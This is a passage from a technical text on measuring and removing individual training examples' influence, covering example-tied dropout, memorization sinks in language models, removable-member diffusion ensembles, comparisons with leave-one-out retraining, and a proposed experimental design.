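A network that had never seen the wrong labels would still match a few of them by chance. With its reserved units off, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 17.3% of the test images. If it gets the true class of the mislabeled images wrong equally often, one in nine of those errors should match the random wrong label, or about 1.9% of the images. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. The measured figures are only slightly higher, so the shared units retained few of the wrong labels even though they were trained on every mislabeled image.

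Having fewer active units does not explain this result. Maini and colleagues also trained one network with only 40% of its weights and another with a comparable amount of ordinary dropout, and both learned more than 99% of the wrong labels.

They could reduce the damage to clean images only by allowing more leakage. In one series of CIFAR-10 runs, they raised the share of units that were always on from 10% to 60%. With the reserved units off, accuracy on clean images rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, while matches with the wrong labels rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

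Most of the clean images that the network got wrong after ablation were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled in the original dataset. A network trained without one of these images might well get it wrong too. But this ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the mislabeled 4, because it also removes what the network memorized about unusual 7s.

#### Why this does not measure one example

Switching off all the reserved units removes what they learned from all 50,000 images at once. The resulting network is the same whichever example is being studied, so this method cannot isolate the contribution of the mislabeled 4.

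The combined effect can be large. Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the method to a network that classifies photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond. Only 1% of the training photographs showed blond men. Switching off the reserved units raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from about 45% to about 80%. Removing any single photograph from the training set would be very unlikely to raise accuracy that much.

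Comparing the shared units alone with the shared units plus the 4's reserved ones would not isolate the 4's effect, because thousands of other images also use those reserved units and the 4 has trained every shared unit. Another option is to turn on all the reserved units except the 4's. If each image uses 20% of the pool, this would activate 80% of it at once, a combination that never occurred in training.

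Example-tied dropout therefore permits leakage by design, because every example trains the shared units. Its usual ablation also causes collateral damage to what the network learned from other unusual images. The method falls short of the third condition, matching the result of retraining, because the shared units were always trained alongside some reserved units but are used alone afterwards. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute a loss of accuracy in their tests of the method to this mismatch.

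#### Random errors and shared patterns

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 training images by giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of images from two classes, or adding a small mark to images and labeling them all as the same class. Example-tied dropout worked well against the random labels but failed against the mark. The network learned the same rule from all the marked images, so the rule ended up in the shared units like any other common pattern.

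Averaged over the three kinds of corruption, the CIFAR-10 network assigned 57.0% of the corrupted images to their true class, compared with 35.3% for an ordinary network of the size that remains after ablation. Its accuracy on clean test images was 88.0%, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network. Example-tied dropout made almost no difference for a vision transformer trained on SVHN, which assigned 59.9% of corrupted images to their true class with it and 59.4% without it.

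The result with the mark is a failure if the goal is to remove all the marked images, but not by the standard of leave-one-out retraining, because a network retrained without one of them would still learn the rule from the other 999.

Schoepf and colleagues also gave all the corrupted images the same mask from the start of training, so they had to know in advance which images were corrupted. The reserved units then captured the mark. How the experimenter assigns the masks therefore partly determines whether an ablation removes the effect of one image or of a whole group.

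### Memorization sinks in language models

Ghosal and colleagues adapted example-tied dropout to language models, which can memorize passages that recur in their training text. Each passage has an identifier that determines which reserved neurons, or "sinks", are on when the model trains on it. Exact copies of a passage share an identifier and therefore the same sinks, so the method is meant to remove what the model memorized from all the copies together, not from a single copy.

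In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a passage between repetitions because other text changes the same weights. A sink is on for only some of that other text, so it forgets less of the passage and can accumulate what is specific to it. This reduces the training pressure on the shared neurons to memorize the passage.

For the main experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with about 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. They made 30% of the neurons in the masked layers sinks and turned on 30% of those for each story, so each sink was on for about 6,000 stories. They compared this model with two ordinary models, one trained on the same text and one without the repeated stories.

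The ordinary model trained on the repeated stories had a loss close to zero on them. With its sinks off, the new model's loss on those stories was about 66% of the loss of the model that had never seen them. Judged against retraining without the stories, that gap of about a third is leakage, but it may not all be memorized wording. With its sinks off, the new model also predicted unseen stories better than the model trained without the repeated ones, so the shared neurons had learned something general from them.

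Ghosal and colleagues want to keep this general learning, so they aim for a different counterfactual from leave-one-out retraining. They want a model that learned from the repeated stories without memorizing them, whereas a model retrained without the stories would lose both the memorized wording and the general learning. The better their method preserves that learning, the more the resulting model differs from the retrained one.

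They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens, mostly from a general collection of text, with 5,000 children's stories repeated. Here the comparison model was trained on each story once, so the comparison measures the effect of removing repetitions, not of removing a story altogether. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Predictions on new stories were as good as the comparison model's or better.

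The method depends on giving copies of a document the same identifier. In the smaller experiment, it still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had a wrong identifier, but was much less effective at 50%. In the larger models, the identifier is calculated from all the tokens in the document, so a copy with one word changed would generally get a different set of sinks.

### Measuring leakage against retrained models

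In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) expressed leakage as an equivalent amount of training data. They worked with a whole language instead of single examples. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and in each block of the network they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish.

Text labeled as Spanish could update only these reserved parts and the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The embeddings stay on after ablation, so even labeled Spanish could leave a trace there. The researchers switched the reserved parts off while training on a quarter of the English text. This prevents the reserved parts from causing an indirect leak during those steps, because what they have learned cannot affect the errors on that text. The rest of the English text was unlabeled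 and could update the whole network.

To test for leakage, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled as well. After training, they switched off the reserved parts and measured the loss on Spanish. They then compared this loss with that of ordinary models trained on all the English text plus known amounts of Spanish. The losses matched at 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was equivalent to less than 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish. With other amounts of unlabeled text, up to 40% of the Spanish, the figure was between 0.5% and 2%. Smaller models leaked more.

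The unlabeled Spanish could have changed every weight, so these low figures suggest that most of what the model learned from it went into the reserved parts. Shilov and colleagues also tested this more directly by running text through a trained model without any restrictions, and Spanish produced much larger gradients in the reserved parts than English did.

Even when the ablated model matches a retrained model's loss on Spanish, the two are not equivalent. The ablated model's loss on English was higher than that of models trained after deleting the labeled Spanish text. The scale would also be hard to build for a single example. Adding Spanish text changes the loss on Spanish enough to give a clear curve, but the effect of one ordinary example is usually too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

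## Ensembles with removable members, tested against retraining

One can avoid leakage by building a model from several separately trained networks and switching off every network trained on a given image. Zheng Dai and David Gifford did this in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* and compared the results with leave-one-out retraining, first for whole classes of images and then for single images. Their models are small image generators. Dai and Gifford use a classifier in only one of these tests, to identify which digit or garment a generated image shows.

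The generators are diffusion models. During training, the program adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of 50 steps. Some programs also add a little new noise at every step. Given the same noise throughout, a network always produces the same picture. An experimenter can therefore save the noise behind a picture, remove a training image from the model, and generate a second picture from the same noise. The experimenter then measures the training image's effect as the distance between the two pictures, rather than as a difference in loss. Dai and Gifford mostly use the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.

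This comparison relies on separately trained generators turning the same noise into similar pictures. In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), generators trained independently on CIFAR-10 did this, and their pictures were nearly indistinguishable.

### A code for every image

The ensemble has $n$ members, each a complete diffusion model. Every step uses the average of the members' noise predictions. A coding scheme determines which images each member trains on.

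1. Give every training image its own binary code, a string of $n$ digits with exactly $h$ ones.
2. Train member $i$ on the images whose code has a one in position $i$.
3. To remove an image, switch off every member that has a one in the image's code, and average the predictions of the rest.

The removal is exact because the members train independently, so the remaining ones would be the same if the image had never been in the training set. The members share no weights, so the image cannot affect the remaining ones indirectly, as it can in turn-over dropout.

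A picture can still influence an ensemble through a shared component after the members trained on it are removed. The generators of faces and paintings work on compressed images, and most of them use the autoencoder (the network that compresses and restores images) from Stable Diffusion. Its vast training set may include some of the same pictures. For two of the face ensembles, the researchers avoided this problem by training their own autoencoder on separate photographs.

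Switching off the members that trained on one image always leaves at least one member that trained on any other image. Let $S(z)$ be the set of members that trained on image $z$. Every image has its own code, so for any other image $z'$, the sets $S(z)$ and $S(z')$ differ. Both sets have $h$ members, so $S(z')$ must contain at least one member outside $S(z)$, and that member remains when $z$ is removed.

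The proof depends on every code having the same number of ones. Otherwise, removing an image with the code 1110 would also remove an image with the code 1100. With 22 members, the usual number in these experiments, there are still 705,432 codes with 11 ones.

### Removing one image reweights the others

Four members are enough for six images if every code has two ones. The table shows what happens when we remove the image with the code 1100.

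| Code | Members trained on the image | Share of members before | Share of members after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1100 | 1 and 2 | half | none |
| 1010 | 1 and 3 | half | half |
| 1001 | 1 and 4 | half | half |
| 0110 | 2 and 3 | half | half |
| 0101 | 2 and 4 | half | half |
| 0011 | 3 and 4 | half | all |

The removal leaves members 3 and 4. Four of the other images keep their share of the ensemble, but image 0011 goes from being in half the members to being in all of them. If the ensemble now generates a different image, the reason may be that 1100 is gone or that 0011 counts for more. Exact removal of one image still reweights other data, which is a form of collateral damage even though no other image is lost.

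Larger ensembles have the same problem. With 16 members and random codes of eight ones, about 38% of the other images keep exactly half of the remaining members. For another 49%, the share changes to three eighths or five eighths, and for the rest it is further from half.

Dai and Gifford (2023) prove in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that codes can keep all the other images equally represented after any removal only if there are at least as many members as images, apart from the trivial case of a single member. Their proof treats each code as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the $n$ members. If all codes have the same number of ones and every pair of images shares the same number of members, the points are all equally far apart and lie in a flat space of $n - 1$ dimensions. Such a space can hold at most $n$ equally distant points, just as a sheet of paper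 can hold at most three.

A code can be balanced when the experimenter removes a few large groups instead of single images. In 2023, Dai and Gifford trained seven members on seven classes of digits, with each class in three members and each pair of classes together in exactly one. Removing a class leaves four members, and each remaining class is in two of them. Removing a picture's own class changed the picture's class 93% of the time, but removing some other class also changed it 43% of the time. Unequal reweighting cannot explain the 43%, because the code treats all the remaining classes alike. The removed class may have influenced the picture, or the drop from seven members to four may have been enough to change it. Dai and Gifford say these explanations are hard to separate.

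Because it leaves a smaller ensemble, ablation also gives a different result from retraining, as in the earlier example of two averaged networks. Retraining the whole ensemble without $z$, with the same codes and seeds, would produce the members that ablation leaves on plus $h$ others, trained on the rest of their images. A direct test of ablation would train these $h$ members and check whether adding them changes the picture.

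*Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* includes a theorem that bounds the average error over random assignments of the codes. The error is the difference between the ablated ensemble and an ideal one that has members for every possible subset of the data without $z$. The bound grows with the square of the number of images and shrinks as the number of available codes increases. For 384 images and 16 members, as in the single-image test below, the bound is about 16 times the largest possible error, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. An experimenter also has only one assignment of codes, so its uneven weights do not average out.

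### Removing a whole class

The ensembles generate images reasonably well. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of image quality, compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. After training on 256 MNIST digits, the ensemble scored 6.2 and a single diffusion model scored 4.5. With 8,192 digits, the ensemble did better than the single model, scoring 2.0 against 3.7, but on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs it did slightly worse, scoring 5.0 against 4.2.

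The researchers first compared ablation with retraining on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each dataset has ten classes. On each, they trained a six-member ensemble in which all images of a class had the same code, so that ablation removed the whole class. They also trained 11 single models, one on all the images and ten that each lacked one class. They then used a classifier to sort 5,100 generated pictures and measure how often each model generated each class.

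Ablation and retraining both made the removed class much rarer, and *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* describes the declines as comparable. One exception was that pullovers seemed to become more common when a model trained without any pullovers. The researchers put this down to the classifier, because pullovers, dresses and shirts look alike at such a low resolution. The classifier recognized 97.9% of the digits in its test set but only 63.8% of the clothing, so the clothing results are less reliable. (The paper gives a higher figure, 80.8%, for clothing images altered to fool the classifier, so the two figures may be the wrong way round.)

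This test is a useful check that ablation removes what it should, but it is easy to pass because removing a class takes away about a tenth of the data, including every example of how to draw that class. A method could pass and still be poor at finding the effect of one digit among hundreds of similar ones.

### Removing a single image

For the second comparison, the researchers trained a 16-member ensemble on 384 images, each with its own code. They also trained 385 single models, one on all 384 images and one for each image left out. All the single models had the same starting weights and the same batches, except that an all-black image replaced the removed one.

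The black image keeps the batches aligned, but each of the 384 retrained models learned from it and the full model did not, so the measured change combines the effects of removing one image and adding another. Setting the removed image's weight in the loss to zero, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would have avoided this. The same black image is added in every run, so it probably distorts the size of the effects more than their order.

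An ensemble and a single network are different models, so the researchers compared ablation and retraining indirectly. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they made two lists:

- the eight training images most similar to the picture, by Euclidean distance
- the eight training images whose removal changed the picture most.

They then counted the pictures for which at least one training image was on both lists. The count was 272 for ablation and 283 for retraining. Random lists would give about 159, with a standard deviation of 12, so both counts are well above chance. On the second dataset, the counts were 296 for ablation and 306 for retraining, if the paper lists its results in the same order for both datasets.

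Four other measures of visual similarity gave much the same result. Retraining had the higher count in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by a small margin.

#### Why equal counts are weak evidence

These counts show how often each method agrees with visual similarity, not how often the methods agree with each other. Suppose training images 1 to 8 look most like a given picture. Ablation might select image 3 and seven dissimilar images, while retraining selects image 6 and seven other dissimilar images. Both methods would have a match, although their lists shared no images. The methods could also produce similar totals by finding matches for largely different pictures.

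Under either method, no image appeared on both lists for nearly three quarters of the pictures. For these pictures, the test does not show whether ablation and retraining selected the same images.

Both methods could also combine a weak signal with different kinds of noise. The researchers retrained only once for each missing image, and Speck and Shepard's experiment showed how a small change early in training can grow into a general difference between models. Ablation involves no new training, but it reweights the other images. Either source of noise could push an unrelated image into the top eight. The counts would be similar if ablation imitated retraining well, but they would also be similar if both methods detected a little of the same visual similarity and were otherwise unrelated.

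Dai and Gifford warn against treating a match with visual similarity as a measure of performance. Their conclusion that ablation and retraining behave similarly is true of this one statistic. To show that ablation can replace retraining for individual images, they would have to compare the two rankings directly.

### A faster approximation with too many matches

Even without retraining, an experimenter has to draw a new picture for every removed image. Differential ablation estimates these pictures instead. It gives each member a weight in the average and calculates how the picture changes as the weights change. Let $c$ be the list of weights, $\mathcal{G}(c)$ the picture that the ensemble draws from fixed noise, and $u$ the list of ones that stands for the intact ensemble. Then

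$$\mathcal{G}(c) \approx \mathcal{G}(u) + J\,(c - u),$$

where $J$ is a table with one column per member, showing how fast each pixel changes as that member's weight rises. After calculating $J$ once for a picture, the experimenter can estimate the effect of removing any training image with one multiplication.

The formula is most accurate for small changes in the weights, but ablation makes large ones. When ablation turns off half the members, their weights fall from 1 to 0 and the other members' weights rise from 1 to 2. Differential ablation therefore extrapolates, much as the influence function did for the four chairs.

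On the test with 384 images, differential ablation had 838 matches with visual similarity, compared with 272 for exact ablation. On the second dataset it had 659, compared with 296. Differential ablation is meant to predict what exact ablation would do, so its higher counts are not an improvement. A perfect approximation would have had 272 matches on the first test. If both counts on that test come from the same 1,024 pictures, then for at least 566 of them only differential ablation had a match, so the two methods' top-eight lists must differ for those pictures.

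The four-member ensemble shows one way the approximation can go wrong. Removing image 1100 changes the weights from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 2, 2), and removing image 0011 changes them to (2, 2, 0, 0). These changes are exact opposites, so the formula predicts equal and opposite changes in the picture, and a ranking by distance would always tie the two images. Exact ablation leaves members 3 and 4 in the first case and members 1 and 2 in the second, and the two pairs' pictures may differ from the full ensemble's by different amounts. The formula would miss that difference. With 384 random codes from a 16-member ensemble, only about 3% of the images would have such an opposite, so this flaw explains few of the extra matches.

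A better test is to compare the approximation with exact ablation. The researchers did this for all their main ensembles and found that the approximation captured both the ranking of the removals and the changes in individual pixels. In their 2023 experiments, it also did significantly better than simpler shortcuts, such as leaving out the ablated members only at the last step. These results support using the approximation as a rough guide. But a method can rank hundreds of removals fairly well overall and still get the top eight wrong, which matters because someone looking for influential images usually wants those eight.

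Exact and differential ablation both depend on an image only through its code. This may help explain an odd result from 2023, when differential ablation ranked certain celebrity photographs among the most influential for many unrelated pictures. An image could look influential for so many pictures because its code happens to switch off an unusual combination of members.

### Smaller effects in larger training sets

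Because ablation needs no retraining, Dai and Gifford could calculate how each possible removal would change a generated picture. They did this for 23 ensembles, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. They generated up to 100 pictures from each ensemble, but only six from each of the two trained on 50,000 CIFAR photographs. For some datasets, one removal took out all the photographs of a celebrity or all the works of an artist. Dai and Gifford call the largest change that any removal makes to a picture that picture's "counterfactual radius".

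The average radius shrank as the training set grew, following a straight line on logarithmic scales (p < 0.00000001). If the line continues, a training set of 100 million images would give a radius of about 7, a change the researchers consider imperceptible. That training set would be more than 600 times larger than any they tested. The trend was weaker with four other measures of visual similarity. It was statistically significant for two of them but not for the other two (p = 0.06 and 0.14).

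The influence of similar-looking images also faded as training sets grew. In small sets, removing the image that looked most like a generated picture tended to change the picture more than most other removals, but in large sets it often made no more difference than removing any other image. A training set of 8,192 digits contained some almost identical to the generated ones, yet removing them caused no visible change. This is the problem of duplicates again, because a large set of handwritten digits usually has other examples from which the model can learn nearly the same thing.

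Other research suggests why the radius shrinks. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of generators on sets of faces with no photographs in common. When each set had up to 100 faces, the generators reproduced their training images. When each had 100,000, both generators in a pair produced nearly identical images from the same noise, and these no longer resembled any training image. Replacing all 100,000 photographs made little difference, so replacing one should usually make even less.

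The members of a large ensemble should therefore also be nearly alike, so that switching off half of them changes little. The counterfactual radius thus partly measures how similar the members have become. A small radius is more convincing than a large one, because a large change may come from reweighting or from the smaller ensemble. If the picture hardly changes despite both, a model that never trained on the image can evidently produce almost the same picture.

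In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), however, generators trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces gave different results when they started from a slightly noisy image. A training image's influence might therefore survive in the fine details that a generator settles in its last steps.

Shared noise can also make two models look more alike than their training would suggest. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), two generators that differed in almost every respect, with only 500 training images each, produced very similar pictures when the program injected the same noise at every step. With different injected noise, the similarity disappeared. Keeping the noise fixed is still the right way to ask what would have happened to one particular picture, but a small distance alone does not show that the training data had little effect. The trend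 with training-set size is harder to explain by shared noise, because the researchers kept the noise fixed at every size.

Stronger evidence comes from retraining. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a news article about the published version of this research, reports that Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 models on small datasets and again found that effects shrank as the training set grew. The decline persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data each time, so it is not only due to each image being a smaller part of a larger set. These results support the general trend without relying on ablation, but they do not show that ablation gives the right effect for any particular image.

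### Pictures that no single removal changes

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* calls a picture "unattributable" if its counterfactual radius is exactly zero, meaning the model generates the same picture no matter which source of data one removes. An exact match is very unlikely when pixels can take any shade of gray, so the researchers trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 pictures it generated, 14 (about 0.4%) were unattributable.

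To save computation, the researchers randomly divided 59,984 digits into 190 groups of about 316 and removed one group at a time instead of single images. The ensemble had 20 members, each trained on about a tenth of the data, so each removal switched off about two members instead of the usual half. Switching off so few members makes an unchanged picture more likely, and the restriction to black and white hides any change too small to flip a pixel. Removing hundreds of digits at once, however, makes an unchanged picture less likely. For every digit in the training set, the experiment produced a model that had never been trained on that digit or the others in its group, and that still generated exactly the same 14 pictures.

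The researchers argue that no single source is then responsible for the picture. They also suggest that such pictures might fall outside existing copyright standards, because the model did not need access to any particular work to draw them. MIT describes the connection between a picture and its training data as having "disappeared". The experiment supports this only when one source is removed at a time. The 14 digits still came from a model that learned what digits look like from its training set. Removing enough groups together would presumably change them, because groups that have no effect when removed separately can have a large effect when removed together, as with the two small chairs in the second-hand store.

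A large radius can be misleading too, because all these measurements are based on one picture generated from one set of random noise. Dai and Gifford point out that a removal could completely change what the model generates from that noise without changing how likely the model is to generate the original picture, because the same digit would come from different noise. To find out whether an artist's work made a certain kind of picture more common, someone would have to compare many pictures from the two models.

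## Checking agreement on a small image classifier

In their test on image generators, Dai and Gifford counted how often each method agreed with visual similarity, so they could not show whether the methods agreed with each other. A small classifier allows a more direct comparison because each effect is a single number, the change in loss on a chosen image. An experimenter can remove the same training images by ablation and by retraining, measure both effects on the same inputs, and compare the results number by number. Several published experiments do part of this.

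### Turn-over dropout as a memorization score

Liu and colleagues used turn-over dropout to estimate each training image's influence on itself, and used this as a memorization score. They gave 20,000 MNIST digits random labels, and these digits scored higher than the rest, as they should. But they treat the score as a substitute for leave-one-out retraining, which they consider computationally infeasible, and their main results don't compare the two.

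They came closest to a retraining check when they sorted CIFAR-10 images by score and trained a new network on only a low-scoring subset. The network learned those images quickly but improved only marginally on an equally large high-scoring subset. Training on the high-scoring subset instead helped with both. This is consistent with high-scoring images containing information that the others lack. However, the experiment leaves out a whole subset at once, and another measure of difficulty, such as how late a network learns an image, might have sorted the images similarly.

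### Estimates checked one image at a time

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, show how to run such a check on individual images, although their estimates come from a formula and not from ablation. They estimate how removing image $i$ changes the network's prediction for that image as

$$\sigma(f_i(\theta^{\setminus i})) - \sigma(f_i(\theta)) \approx \sigma'(f_i(\theta))\, v_i\, e_i.$$

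Here $f_i$ is the network's raw output for the image, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns it into a probability, with slope $\sigma'$. The error $e_i$ is the predicted probability minus the target. The variance $v_i$ is large when the training data do not determine the output for this image well. Suppose a network assigns the label "9" a probability of 0.8 for the mislabeled 4 and 0.99 for an ordinary 9. If the variances are equal and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the estimated drop after removal is more than 300 times as large for the mislabeled digit.

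To test the formula, Nickl and colleagues removed 1,000 randomly chosen images from MNIST, 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, one at a time. After each removal, they continued training from the finished weights for 200 or 300 passes through the data. They then plotted the measured changes against the estimates. Ranking the images by estimated change gave roughly the same order as ranking them by measured change. Most images had almost no effect, and a small fraction accounted for most of the large effects.

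A test of ablation could copy the random selection, the single removals and the point-by-point plot from Nickl and colleagues, but it would have to change several other parts of their method. They used warm-start retraining without correcting for the extra training, and they measured the change only on the removed image. They also summed the absolute changes over all the classes, so an estimate with the wrong sign would still look correct.

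### Unlearned models compared with retrained ones

Research on unlearning compares altered networks directly with retrained ones, usually after removing many images at once. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, 2024) chose three sets of 3,000 images, with low, medium and high memorization scores, from a CIFAR-10 training set of 45,000. They applied seven unlearning methods to each set and counted the images that the resulting network and a retrained network classified differently. They reported disagreement of about 3–5% for weakly memorized images and 7–15% for strongly memorized ones, although their detailed results reach 13.5% and 18.5% respectively.

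These percentages look low until one compares them with doing nothing. The original network, which had unlearned nothing, disagreed with the retrained one on only 3.6% of images for the weakly memorized set and 7.3% for the strongly memorized set. None of the seven methods did better than this on the first set. On the second, only fine-tuning did, with 7.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. (Fine-tuning here means continuing to train on the remaining images, so it is a form of warm-start retraining.)

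The percentages evidently cover many images besides the removed ones. Zhao and colleagues also calculate a score by multiplying three factors, one each for the removed images, the remaining training images and the test images. Each factor is 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the two networks on that group. For the strongly memorized set, the original network scored 0.23. Removing 3,000 of 45,000 images should hardly change accuracy on the other two groups, so the networks' accuracy on the removed images must have differed by roughly 75 percentage points.

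Fine-tuning raised this score from 0.23 to 0.76, but the share of images with different answers barely changed. A method can therefore get much closer to the retrained network's accuracy without agreeing with it on many more images. Even two networks retrained with different seeds would disagree on some images, so a fair test would also measure that disagreement.

### Classifiers with deletable entries

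Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, built classifiers in which deleting a training example is a kind of ablation. Their network, a small vision transformer, has an external memory with one entry per training image. Each entry has a key, which a separate frozen network calculates from the image, and a token, a list of 128 numbers trained along with the classifier's weights. To classify an image, the program finds the four entries with the most similar keys, runs the classifier once with each token, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. To forget a training image, it deletes that image's entry.

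During training, the network sometimes runs without the token or without the image, and sometimes receives a blend of tokens from similar images. This is meant to keep information specific to an image in that image's token. But every image also trains the shared weights, so this information can leak into them, and Laguna and colleagues say their design offers no formal guarantee against it.

They compare the network after deletion with a network of the same design retrained without the deleted images, which is the right standard. In one experiment, repeated for 20 different images, they deleted a single CIFAR-10 image. The networks still classified 19 of the 20 deleted images correctly, compared with 18 for the retrained networks. These totals are weak evidence of agreement, because both kinds of network also classify more than 92% of unseen test images correctly. The networks would probably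 have classified most of the 20 images correctly even if deletion had removed nothing, and the few errors could be on different images.

Laguna and colleagues also ranked each deleted image among 50 images of the same class to look for signs that it had been in the training set. The average percentile was 53.9 after deletion and 49.7 after retraining; chance would give 50. With only 20 images, chance would typically move the average by about six points, so this test could easily miss modest leakage.

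Larger deletions reveal some differences from retraining. After 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images were deleted, the network classified 80.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.1% for a retrained network. After a whole class was deleted from CIFAR-10, the network still recognized 3.7% of that class's training images, whereas the retrained network, which had never seen the class, recognized none. That knowledge must have come from parts of the network that deletion left in place.

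Deleting the entry most similar to an image lowered accuracy on other images by 1.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points for a set of skin photographs. The researchers regard such small declines as a sign of robustness. But retraining without the similar image might also have changed some of those answers. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the decline is unintended damage and how much comes from removing the similar image's actual influence.

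### The highest correlation a perfect estimate could reach

Even an ablation method that got every average LOO effect exactly right would not correlate perfectly with the measured effects, because the measurements vary with the seed. To find the noise ceiling, write the effect that one seed gives for removed image $i$ as

$$M_i = \tau_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the average effect over all seeds and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If the noise is independent from seed to seed, has the same variance for every seed and is unrelated to $\tau$, the correlation between the effects from two seeds is

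$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the reliability of a single seed. A perfect estimate equals $\tau$, and its correlation with the effects from one seed is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}} = \sqrt{r}.$$

With K and Søgaard's correlation of 0.043 between seeds, the ceiling is about 0.21. A test against one retraining run per image could therefore give a perfect method a correlation of only 0.21. Averaging over $k$ seeds raises the reliability to $r_k = kr/(1 + (k-1)r)$, by the formula already used for K and Søgaard's letters, and the ceiling to $\sqrt{r_k}$. The results for 50 seeds depend heavily on which of K and Søgaard's correlations one starts from:

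| Starting point | Correlation between single seeds | Ceiling, 1 seed | Reliability, 50 seeds | Ceiling, 50 seeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Digits, new starting weights | 0.043 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Digits, single networks in the averaging experiment | 0.238 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The calculation also assumes that the effects are equally reliable for every test image, and K and Søgaard's results cast doubt on this. The formula predicts from 0.238 that averages over 20 networks should correlate at 0.86, but K and Søgaard measured 0.595. Differences between test images could explain the shortfall. If half the test images had a correlation of 0.086 between seeds and the other half had no repeatable effects, the average would still be 0.043, but the average ceiling for 50 seeds would be 0.45 instead of 0.83.

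An experimenter should therefore estimate the ceiling from the new data, separately for each test image. One can split the seeds in half, average the effects within each half, correlate the two sets of averages, and use the formula with $k = 2$ to find the reliability of the full set. Ablation scores are also noisy. If their reliability is $q$, the ceiling falls to $\sqrt{r_k\, q}$, or 0.69 if both reliabilities are 0.69.

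This ceiling applies to estimates of the average effect. Ablating the same network that serves as the baseline for retraining might also capture effects specific to that run, in which case agreement for a single seed could exceed the ceiling.

The language-model experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the ceiling matters. For each test passage, they ranked the 50 removed training passages by estimated effect and by measured effect. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.397 for their method and 0.365 for an earlier gradient-based one. Li and colleagues report no ceiling. If it were 0.83, their method would be about halfway to it, but 0.397 could also be close to the best possible result. Their confidence interval of 0.385 to 0.408 accounts for the choice of test passages but not for the choice of the 50 removed passages, so a different 50 might give a result outside the interval.

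### A design for a direct test

The test below is a proposal based on these studies. It trains the same number of models as Li and colleagues did, and it uses turn-over dropout because that method gives every image its own mask.

1. Take about 1,000 MNIST digits and give 10% of them random wrong labels. Before calculating any scores, choose 25 mislabeled and 25 correctly labeled digits at random.
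2. For each of 50 seeds, draw new masks and train a small network on all the digits, with every layer masked.
3. For the same seed, train 50 more networks that each lack one of the chosen digits. Match the starting weights and batches as Li and colleagues did, and keep the other digits' masks the same. This makes 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs in all.
4. Calculate the ablation scores from the networks trained on all the digits, and the LOO effects by comparing each reduced network with the full network for its seed.
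5. Measure both on the removed digit and on several hundred test digits, then average over the seeds.

Both measurements use the same architecture and the same masks, so a mismatch cannot come from comparing a masked network with an ordinary one. (A match would still hold only for masked networks.)

The same runs can also show where a mismatch comes from. Let $L_D(m)$ be the loss on the chosen image when a network trained on all the data runs with the removed digit's own mask, and let $\tilde{m}$ be the flipped mask. Then

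$$\begin{aligned}
L_D(\tilde{m}) - L_D(m) =\ & \big[L_{D \setminus z}(m) - L_D(m)\big] \\
&+ \big[L_D(\tilde{m}) - L_{D \setminus z}(\tilde{m})\big] \\
&+ \big[L_{D \setminus z}(\tilde{m}) - L_{D \setminus z}(m)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The left side is the ablation score. The first bracket on the right is the effect of retraining, measured with the digit's own mask. The second is leakage, the change the digit made to the half that should not depend on it. The third is the difference between the two halves of a network trained without the digit, which is only noise from the masks.

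Suppose the loss on the mislabeled 4 is 0.04 with its own mask and 0.75 with the flipped one, and that after retraining without it, the losses with those masks are 0.81 and 0.79. The ablation score is 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71, and the retraining effect is 0.81 − 0.04 = 0.77. Of the −0.06 gap between them, leakage accounts for 0.75 − 0.79 = −0.04 and the difference between masks for 0.79 − 0.81 = −0.02. Averaging over many seeds with fresh masks should shrink the mask term toward zero, but it need not shrink the leakage.

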